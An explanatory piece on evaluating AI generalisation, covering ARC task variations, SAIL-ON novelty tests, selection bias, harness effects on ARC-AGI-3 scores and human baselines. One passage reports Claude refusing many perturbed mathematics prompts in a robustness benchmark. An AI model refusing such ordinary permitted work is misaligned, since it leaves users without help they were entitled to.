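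Outside a generator like this one, distance is much harder to define. Bieger and colleagues wanted to plot a system's performance against the distance between its training tasks and the test tasks, but they had no theory of tasks to measure that distance. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues proposed rough levels of difficulty based on their comparison of program diagrams. If a system has learned to search Google and, separately, to save a list to a file, then a request to search Google and save the results counts as medium difficulty, with a distance between 0.4 and 0.7 on their scale from 0 to 1.

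Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, suggests using dates and languages instead. A developer could train a model only on material from before the publication of the Bitcoin white paper, then give it the earlier research that the paper drew on and see whether it can produce something equivalent. Or the developer could remove a subject from the training text in one language and ask the model to write a textbook on it in that language. Using an earlier cut-off date or also removing related subjects would increase the distance between training and test. Hawkins has not run either test. Both would require training a large model on filtered text, which few organisations outside the leading developers can afford. A single later article about Bitcoin that the filter missed could also reveal the answer.

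## Varying the tasks independently of the developer

A system can solve a task by following a rule that works only on the cases it has seen. Swapping the buttons on the household robot's coffee machine can expose such a rule, but only if the developer didn't know the swap was coming. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the changes.

### From new colours to a new setting

In one ARC puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. The table shows four ways to change this puzzle, from mild to severe. Each changed puzzle comes with its own examples, so a solver can still work out what to do.

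| Change | New version of the puzzle | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Names, colours or numbers | A green shape moves towards a yellow one | The system relied on details that don't matter |
| Size | The grid is three times as wide and has five pairs of shapes | Its method works only on small cases, or its mistakes add up over more steps |
| Altered rule | The red shape stops one cell short of the blue one | It repeats a familiar rule without checking that the rule still applies |
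| Same concept, new setting | A text describes a carriage rolling towards a buffer and asks where it stops | It can use the concept only in coloured grids |

A failure supports these readings only if people can still solve the new version. The designer also needs both changes that keep the rule and changes that alter it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends comparing the two. A system that always repeats the rule it knows will still solve a task with new colours, so only an altered rule will reveal the problem. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for example, an agent beat the first level of a game using the theory that it could push boxes, then failed the second because it relied on the same theory.

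Moving a concept to a new setting often changes other parts of the task too. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games, which are played on a grid, as puzzles made of short text strings. The logic could not be copied exactly because some of it is spatial. People need fewer steps than AI models in the original games, but they did not have this advantage in the text versions. If a model does better on the text than on the grid, it may understand the concept equally well in both but have trouble seeing the grid.

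Several earlier language models did worse when familiar tasks were varied. In 2023 Wu and colleagues tested models on "counterfactual" tasks, which change an assumption that normally holds. One task was addition in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13. The models did much worse than in base 10, although the method of carrying is the same. GSM-Symbolic, from 2024, puts new names and numbers into questions from the school arithmetic test GSM8K. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes it as changing surface details while keeping the mathematical structure.

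GPT-3 had matched people on letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied these puzzles by putting the alphabet in an unusual order. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites this study and another as evidence that GPT-3 and GPT-4 struggled with variations that did not affect people.

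Beger and colleagues also tried a very mild change on a later model, GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits that stand for colours in ARC grids with symbols such as ! and @. Averaged over two runs, the model's score on the public tasks fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect the model had become too used to the digits through training on ARC tasks. It may also find digits easier to process than punctuation in any puzzle. Testing a model that had never trained on ARC would help separate these explanations.

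### Right answers from unintended rules

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced ConceptARC, which consists entirely of variations on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten hand-made puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 grids. The designers wanted the puzzles to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives the original results as 91% for people, 52% for a program that had won an ARC competition and 25% for GPT-4.

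By 2025 OpenAI's o3 could solve 76% of the grids on its first attempt, compared with 73% for people. To check whether it was using the intended concepts, Beger and colleagues asked o3 and two other models to state the rule along with each answer. One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

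An unintended rule can also produce the right answer by luck. The researchers classified the rules by hand and found that an unintended or wrong rule came with about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini, 19% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% of those from people. The stated rules are reasonable evidence of how the models worked, because over 90% of the answers the researchers checked matched the rule that came with them.

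The comparison with people is less certain. People saw pictures, while the models received digits, which make rules about numbers more likely. The researchers also couldn't classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the figure for people would be 26%, almost the same as for o3.

A score can also understate how much a model understands. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it produced the right grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. Asking for the rule therefore helps show when a score overstates or understates a model's understanding, although reading thousands of rules takes a lot of work.

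### Results for models from 2026

With only three test grids per puzzle, a model can solve all three using a rule that would fail on a fourth. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the eight language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

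Occasional slips could explain some of this gap. A model that had every rule right but made a mistake on one grid in ten would complete only about 35% of the puzzles. The results for each concept are more informative. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the grids about finding a centre, but only 36% of those about "same and different" and 33% of those about counting.

The leading commercial models seem to handle mild changes better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 textual changes to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most of the leading models held up well, whereas the average loss of accuracy among open models reached 54%. Claude was an exception because it refused many of the altered prompts. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would underestimate its mathematical ability, so it is better to report refusals separately.

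Models still perform worse when the changes affect longer tasks. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has work from banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon has long jobs in ordinary software. They made 12 altered versions of each task by removing information, adding irrelevant information or introducing errors. The changes affected the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the tool descriptions.

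| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Average of all ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but its score fell by almost half on the altered versions. Inaccurate information about tools was especially harmful when it caused no error message. Rewriting a tool's description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool.

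One weakness of the experiment is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose and wrote the changes and also took the test, which could have given it an advantage. The results are weak evidence that it did, since its loss was one of the smallest on APEX-Agents but close to the average on Toolathlon. A tester can avoid the doubt by having a model that isn't taking the test choose and write the changes. Small differences between models also mean little, because each benchmark had only 25 original tasks.

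### SAIL-ON's separate teams

The US defence research agency DARPA went further in separating developers from testers. Its SAIL-ON programme aimed to develop AI systems that respond well to unexpected changes. DARPA considered this ability important for possible military uses, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). Some teams built the agents, and others devised the changes, called novelties, and ran the tests.

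In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) tested agents on the board game Monopoly. An agent plays a tournament of many games. The first few follow the usual rules, and then one change takes effect and stays until the end of the tournament. The agent has to report when it notices the change, and it can't go offline to retrain. The evaluators had about 45 to 50 changes and kept the program that generated them secret.

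A small change to a game's board can matter a lot or not at all. In ordinary Monopoly, a player must own both dark blue properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, before building on either. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build on it immediately, and a good player will take advantage of that. If both properties turn lime green, nothing important changes. Using both versions lets a tester see whether an agent understands why the colours matter.

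Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report an independent evaluation of their agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. The agent won 76% of games against three standard opponents before any change.

| Kind of change | Games won after easy changes | After medium changes | After hard changes | Hard changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
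| New kinds of object or action | 71% | 65% | 29% | 48% |
| New values, such as rents | 70% | 94% | 62% | 75% |
| New layout or colour groups | 75% | 78% | 82% | 32% |

The agent coped well with new layouts even though it usually failed to report them. It calculated the value of each move from the current board, so it could adjust without recognising that anything had changed. It struggled most with hard changes that involved new kinds of object or action. Another team's agent won 43% of games after those changes, although no rival had won more than 64% of ordinary games. Results from ordinary Monopoly would therefore have been a poor guide to which agent would cope best with such changes.

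*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports a later evaluation in which the evaluators also knew nothing about how the agent worked. The agent faced more than 60 changes, of three kinds and three levels of difficulty, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. It detected every change in eight of the nine combinations of kind and difficulty and 80% in the ninth, with no false alarms. Thai and colleagues explain that some changes show up only after a particular action, which the agent might never take. A tester should therefore check that the system encountered the change before counting a failure to detect it.

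These are good results for adaptation within Monopoly. But the builders knew which game their agents would play, and between evaluations they received some of the earlier changes to learn from, so they could prepare for the general kinds of change, though not for the particular ones. Success in SAIL-ON is much weaker evidence that an agent would cope with an unfamiliar game.

*NovPhy* (2023) describes a test that applies SAIL-ON's categories of change to the video game Angry Birds, in which players use a slingshot to fire birds at pigs. The paper compares 47 people with 11 programs. The table shows their success rates for five of the eight changes, after they had some time to adapt.

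| Change | People | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| An object has a new colour | 95% | 80% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| Some objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| The slingshot is on the other side | 97% | 0% |
| Gravity is upside down | 92% | 3% |

The people had only four attempts at each changed situation, while the programs had 40. The program that did best under upside-down gravity fired at random. The learning programs aimed with a tool supplied by the designers that calculated the bird's path for the normal game. It gave the wrong path when the slingshot moved or gravity reversed, and the programs had no way to correct it. Their failure shows that the whole system could not adapt, but the learning method might have adapted with a better tool.

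### Challengers with new questions

A single evaluation team may overlook a weakness that someone else would think of. Jilk (2021), in *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems*, proposes letting anyone challenge the system with new questions. The tester first estimates how likely the system is to match human cognition, using its results on published questions and what is known about how it works. Challengers then present their sets of questions in turn. A good result raises the estimate moderately, and a bad one lowers it sharply. The developer may not retrain the system between challenges.

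Each question is a page-sized image, and the system types its answer. People must average between 75% and 90% on the questions, which prevents a challenger from winning with obscure facts. The graders don't know whether a person or the system wrote an answer.

Jilk suggests an initial estimate of perhaps 10–20% that a promising system matches people. Suppose the tester starts at 20%, and expects a system that matches people to pass a challenge 90% of the time and one that falls short to pass 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, three passes in a row raise the estimate to 31%, 45% and then 59%. A failure after that lowers it to 23%.

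These numbers depend heavily on how often a system that falls short would pass, which nobody knows. If such a system would pass 80% of the time, the same three passes raise the estimate from 20% to only 26%. Challenges that resemble each other should also count for less, because a system that passes one will probably pass the others. Jilk reports no results from using the protocol on an AI system.

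Stuart Armstrong's *General intelligence test* says that a general intelligence should have no "domains of stupidity". Armstrong had objected to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation, because a developer could build a program just to pass it. He proposes that the examiner should instead pick a problem outside the system's area of competence, without hinting at what it will be, and may even change the rules. Only a system that can handle almost anything could then be confident of passing.

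Readers replied that "stupidly" has no clear meaning and that people also do badly in many unfamiliar situations. Armstrong agreed that the idea was not yet well defined and that general intelligence is a matter of degree. One way to make the idea more precise would be to call a result stupid if nine out of ten untrained people do better. One such result would show that the system has a domain of stupidity. No number of passes could rule one out, and even a system that passed in 60 randomly chosen domains might still fail in about 5% of all domains.

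### When the new version is harder for everyone

A lower score on a variation may only mean that the variation is harder. To allow for this, the tester can give people both the original and the variation, then subtract the drop in their score from the drop in the model's. If the model falls from 90% to 70% and people fall from 90% to 85%, the model's excess drop is 20 − 5 = 15 points.

Chance could account for part of that difference. With 200 independent items for each of the four scores, the standard error is

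$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 0.051$$

or 5.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 5 to 25 points. With only 50 items per score, it would run from about −5 to 35, and the tester could not rule out that the model and people were equally affected.

The items also have to be independent. Ten versions of each of 20 puzzles give less information than 200 different puzzles, because a model that fails one version of a puzzle will probably fail the other nine. Similarly, 200 answers from ten people give less information than one answer from each of 200 people.

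The choice between points and percentages matters when the original scores differ. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, models lost an average of 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon. But their original scores on Toolathlon were much lower, so they lost a larger share of them (26%, compared with 22%). Both measures are valid, but a tester should choose one before seeing the results. Comparing a model with people is simpler when both start at about the same level, as in the example above.

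A variation can also be ambiguous. Suppose the red shape in the ARC puzzle always moves to the right in the examples, and the test grid has blue shapes on both sides of it. "Move right until it touches a blue shape" and "move towards the nearest blue shape" would both fit the examples but could give different answers. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed their generated puzzles by hand and found that 6.2% had an inconsistent rule or ambiguous examples, which they corrected.

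Two further checks tested whether the puzzles were solvable. For 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved each of the ten grids. A small network trained on 24 examples per puzzle solved 77% of the grids, compared with 18% when trained on three. This result shows that the rules can be learned, but not that three examples are enough to identify them.

Language models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The models may have seen the original puzzles in training, but the new ones may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the answer now appears as stripes drawn over the grid instead of as separate bars. Without results from people on the new puzzles, we can't tell how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

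The best remedy is to have people solve both versions under the same conditions and remove or rewrite any puzzle whose answer careful solvers disagree on. *NovPhy* also paired every changed task with a normal one and made sure that each could be solved by a different route, so that a player who ignored the change would fail for the intended reason.

### Picking the tasks that a model fails

Even if each variation is fair, the test as a whole can be unfair when someone chooses tasks because a particular model fails them. This is adversarial selection bias. Suppose a challenger privately tries 400 questions on a model that answers 95% of such questions correctly. The model fails 20, and the challenger presents only those, so the model scores 0%. An equally able model that makes its mistakes on other questions might score close to 95% on the same 20, so the test would make two equally able models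 look very different.

Jilk expected challengers to look for questions that make systems fail. The rule about human averages stops them from using obscure questions, but it wouldn't stop them from selecting ones that systems fail, because people might find all 400 questions easy.

A model may fail a task that it passed in an earlier run, even if the task is unchanged, as GPT-5.4 did on the PotARCin tests. Altering only the tasks that a model has passed can therefore exaggerate a weakness. A tester who did this and counted the new failures would find a drop by chance, even if the alterations made no difference. The tester should instead compare the model's average scores on the original and altered versions of all the tasks, over several runs.

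Studying failures is still a good way to find out what went wrong. Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task but failed on the altered one. The model rarely treated the altered information as doubtful and often passed errors along without checking them. Because all 30 cases were failures, they can't show how often the model fails.

To measure how often models fail, the tester should choose the kinds of change and draw the tasks at random before running any model. If a model is needed to find difficult tasks, it should be left out of the ranking. A challenger who searches for a weakness and finds one should publish how many questions they tried, then test the weakness on new questions. For example, suppose a challenger presents 20 questions that a model failed, and most involve counting overlapping shapes. The challenger can write 100 more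 of that kind and count all of them in the score, whether or not the model answers correctly. If people then score 90% and the model 60%, the weakness is real, but much smaller than the model's 0% on the original 20 suggested.

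## Fixing the test conditions

The same model can get very different scores on the same hidden tasks if the test conditions change. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in a run that cost about $26,000, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features, in a run that cost about $19,000.

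### What the model remembers between moves

A language model normally keeps nothing from one request to the next. Each move in an ARC-AGI-3 game is a separate request, so the harness has to send the model any information it needs about earlier moves. The model produces hidden reasoning and then a visible reply that ends with its next move.

Suppose a model works out on its sixth move that the left key rotates a block and that three rotations will open a door. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. If the model recorded only its move, then on the seventh move its notes will show that it pressed the left key but not why, and it will have to work out the rule again.

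The second harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter version (compaction). The model can therefore start its seventh move with the rule and plan it has already formed.

The standard harness still supplies everything a player needs to win, but the model has to predict what will matter later. Astra developed a shorthand for recording such details. In one game, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record that its character was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

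The instructions also affect what a model writes down. The original prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* included the line "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". Most models responded by writing out their reasoning, but the GPT and Gemini models returned only a move and so had no notes to use on later turns. In June 2026 ARC Prize changed the prompt to invite notes explicitly. It did not retest the six models already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

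### How two settings tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than 42 grids at once.

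OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it also uses in its own products. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The original test conditions therefore explain much of the low score. OpenAI gave one score for the two settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private games. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Because the two models were tested on different tasks and under different conditions, the comparison can't show which is better.

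### Reasoning effort

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it replies. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of effort with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
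| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. In this experiment, the choice of harness mattered more than effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

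If Astra did no private reasoning at the lowest setting, the second harness had none to preserve. The rise from 35.2% to 96.7% would then have to come from something else, such as keeping more of the conversation. The published scores don't separate the effect of preserving reasoning from these other effects.

Oddly, Astra also did worse with low reasoning effort than with none under the standard harness. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, where it can serve as notes. Chance may also have contributed, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

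More effort usually costs more. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, the model scored 75.7% at one level of computation and 87.5% with 172 times as much. But with each harness, Astra's cheapest run was the one at maximum effort, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves, and each move requires another paid request. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same level of effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished 3.66 times as fast.

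High effort can also cause technical failures. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could not finish ARC-AGI-2 at maximum effort because its requests timed out, and ARC Prize left that score out. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe a harsher rule, under which missing answers count as wrong. A tester should choose one rule before the test, since counting many timeouts as wrong answers could turn a good score into a bad one.

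### Limits on moves and money

*ARC-AGI-3* stops a model once it has used five times as many moves on a level as the median person. If people typically need 20 moves, the model gets 100. The foundation introduced this limit to save money and expected it to have little effect on scores, because a level solved that slowly would earn at most 4% of the credit.

But a player has to finish each level to reach the next. Suppose a model matches people on the first of five levels, needs six times as many moves as they do on the second, then understands the game and matches them on the last three. Without the limit, it would score about 87% for the game, since later levels count for more. With the limit, it never gets past the second level and scores about 7%. The limit makes little difference to the score of a model that would never have understood the game, but it can make the score far too low for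 one that starts slowly.

A limit on spending has a similar effect. ARC Prize allows no more than $10,000 for a run on the semi-private games, or about $180 per game. Two models that play equally well could get different scores because one developer charges more. After Opus 4.8 went over the limit in June, the foundation said it would set a maximum cost for each game.

All twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than $10,000, so the foundation evidently did not apply the written limit to them. If it stopped another model at $10,000, the smaller budget could explain part of that model's lower score. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

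### Tools and human design work

ARC Prize does not give models tools by default. In a separate test, it put Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict where patrols would go and check those predictions against the screen. The people in the human baseline did not have even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats results obtained with a harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

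Astra wrote those tools itself, but in other harnesses people do some of the thinking for the model. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, researchers at Duke University designed a harness around three public games. It let a model search the record of its earlier moves with Python code instead of fitting every grid into its context. The foundation then tried the harness on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35.

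The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and enter moves well enough to win. It lacked a good way to use its own history, and the researchers' harness supplied one. The harness raised the model's score by 97 points on TR87 but didn't change it on the other game, so neither score with the harness measures the model alone.

*ARC-AGI-3* draws the stronger conclusion that success with such a harness on familiar games does not carry over to unseen ones. These two scores only partly support that, because the researchers' method did carry over to TR87, which was not one of the three games they designed it for.

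Harness design can add a lot to GPT-5.6 Sol's score across the whole ARC-AGI-3 public set. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

| Conditions for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
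|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the test conditions differed in more than the harness. When the model scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score. Keeping the better of two attempts raises the average even if the extra effort doesn't help. For example, a model that is equally likely to score 50 or 90 on each attempt will average 70 with one attempt and 80 under this rule.

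ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows that memory and tools are not always enough for a high score. The foundation adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness with both, and it scored 5.2% on the public games. Retrodict, which makes a model check each proposed rule against its recorded history before making more moves, scored 99.9% for $654. The table doesn't name the models, so part of the gap may come from a stronger model.

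To estimate how much a harness's designers contributed to a score, a tester could freeze the harness and run it on games the designers have never seen. The tester could also replace the model with a weaker one. If the score hardly changed, the harness would account for most of it.

### From no harness to two

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation said its official ranking would use no harness, because a future AGI should not need people to prepare it for each new task. Some software still had to pass the grids and moves between the test and the model, so every model used the same minimal harness. Results from special harnesses went on the community leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported.

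The foundation expected the best general ideas from these harnesses to end up inside commercial models anyway. For example, researchers first added step-by-step reasoning to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model.

By July, OpenAI could argue that the official test left out memory features that its customers already used. According to The Decoder, Chollet replied by ruling out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were available to every customer and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He saw "a potential parity issue" if each company used different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. In September the foundation published both of Astra's results and said it would report the two conditions separately from then on.

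The standard harness makes models from different companies easier to compare, and it gives no credit for memory software that a company has built around its model. But the same conditions can suit one model better than another. If a tester erased every household robot's memory after each movement, the test would treat all the robots alike, but it would mostly reward those that left themselves good notes. Under the standard harness, a model trained to rely on its private reasoning is at the same disadvantage as a robot that relied on its memory.

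Burnell and colleagues argue for testing whole systems because developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and the model may not be separable from the other parts. A test of the model alone also wouldn't show how the product performs in use. They add that the human brain, like these systems, has connected parts with different functions.

They acknowledge that a model would then seem to become more intelligent whenever someone built it a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues therefore want people in the human baseline to have the same tools as the system.

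By that standard, the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, and they had no code or written notes. The standard harness removes the model's memory of its earlier thoughts and lets it take notes instead. It is still better for comparing models from different companies, as long as the report says that the score depends partly on how well each model takes notes.

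### What a test report must state

A reader can't interpret a score without knowing the test conditions. The table lists the main ones, with Astra's best result as an example.

| What to state | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% result |
|---|---|
| Model and reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, high effort |
| Tasks | The semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Memory | Private reasoning preserved between moves; long conversations compacted |
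| Tools | None declared |
| Instructions | In the foundation's public testing software |
| Limits | Five times the human median number of moves per level; spending went over the written limit |
| Number of runs | One |
| Cost | $18,817 at retail prices |
| Preparation | Harness not made for ARC-AGI-3; training on similar games unknown |

Even when a result is well documented, others can repeat it without its test conditions. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but did not name the harness in that sentence.

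ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table, has the same problem. It lists a single score for GPT-6.2 Astra (100.00%) and for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%), and names no harness for either. Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's score came from a harness that preserved its reasoning, but the table doesn't show whether Argon's did too. Readers therefore can't compare two scores for each of these models, as they can for GPT-6 Astra.

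The same column gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6. The first score comes from the official July harness, and the second matches the Provider Adapter result. The Next Web notes that these are two different tests. A fairer comparison is between 7.78% and the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra scored under the standard harness. That is still an eightfold improvement in two months, but the model was far from solving the benchmark under those conditions.

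## Comparing the system with people and computing a score

A household robot that makes coffee in 60% of unfamiliar kitchens has done poorly if ordinary people manage 95%, and well if they manage 50%. A human baseline provides this comparison, but the baseline depends on which people the tester recruits and how the tester treats them.

### Choosing the sample

A small sample is enough to show that people can do a task without training. A claim that a system matches a typical adult requires a sample that represents adults in general, so Burnell and colleagues want one for their profiles. They require participants to have an upper secondary education because they want to predict performance in real situations, which draw on knowledge that people usually develop through schooling.

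The main studies of people on ARC tasks did not use such a sample. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave 1,729 online workers the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, 400 training tasks and 400 harder evaluation tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation ran the studies for the two later versions.

| | ARC-AGI-1, online study | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,729 | 407 | 486 |
| Who they were | Online workers aged 18 to 77 | Members of the public in a conference room | Members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco |
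| Pay | $10, usually for five tasks, and a possible $1 bonus | $115–150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 per task solved | $115–140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 per game solved |
| Average success | 76% of training tasks, 64% of evaluation tasks | 66% of test grids attempted | 42% of plays of the public games |

Chollet wrote on the website Hacker News, as fchollet, that many of the ARC-AGI-3 testers were unemployed or under-employed, whereas many AI benchmarks use people with doctorates. This is good evidence against the suspicion that the sample was elite, but it doesn't make the sample representative, since it includes only people who could get to a test centre in San Francisco and wanted to spend 90 minutes on puzzles for about $130.

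The number of people who try each task matters, as well as the total number tested. If four out of ten people finish a game, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would finish it runs from about 17% to 69%. Testing ten people can show that a game is solvable, but it gives only a rough idea of how hard the game is.

### What to pay and tell participants

In both of the foundation's studies, people had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that this rewards people for skipping hard tasks. For example, a participant stuck on a game might have a 30% chance of solving it with 20 more minutes, while the next game would take 8 minutes with an 80% chance of success. Staying would earn an expected 7.5 cents a minute, while moving on would earn an expected 50 cents a minute.

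*ARC-AGI-3* reports that a small group of people rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions. It also counted a play as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. These rules remove careless players, but they may also remove people who gave up because they were lost, which would make the rest of the sample look better.

LeGris and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person a fixed number of tasks and paying them mostly for taking part. But 26% of the people in the evaluation group left before the end. The researchers calculated that the average would have been 55.9% if those people had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all. A tester who can't prevent people from leaving should publish such a range. A fixed set of tasks, a fixed session length and a bonus for each solution would give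 people less reason to skip tasks or leave early.

Participants should know as much about the test as the machine does. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people received the same prompt as the models and a list of the available actions, and nobody mentioned ARC or AI testing to them. They also had to be new to each game. ARC Prize decided not to base scores on data from people who played online, because some of them might have played anonymously before logging in.

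The $5 bonus did not depend on how many moves people made, although the foundation later used those counts to set the standard for machines. Some people tried to be efficient anyway, but a bonus for using fewer moves might have produced a stricter baseline.

### Matching the machine's conditions

Small differences in conditions can decide whether a machine beats people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 153 people each answer questions about pictures under several viewing conditions. When they saw the picture for only 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they got 67% right, and 13 of the 20 AI models tested did better. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and 6 of the models did better. On one benchmark, human accuracy varied by 24 points across conditions.

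Most published baselines don't give enough detail to check for such effects. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports on benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline. Of the remaining 49, only one stated a time limit for the human participants.

Test conditions can also put people at an unfair disadvantage. On a benchmark called V\*, which asks about small details in large images, people scored at most 61% in the experiment, compared with a published human score of 99%. The participants in the experiment could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. The two scores are also not strictly comparable, because the experiment used only some of the questions and fewer answer options.

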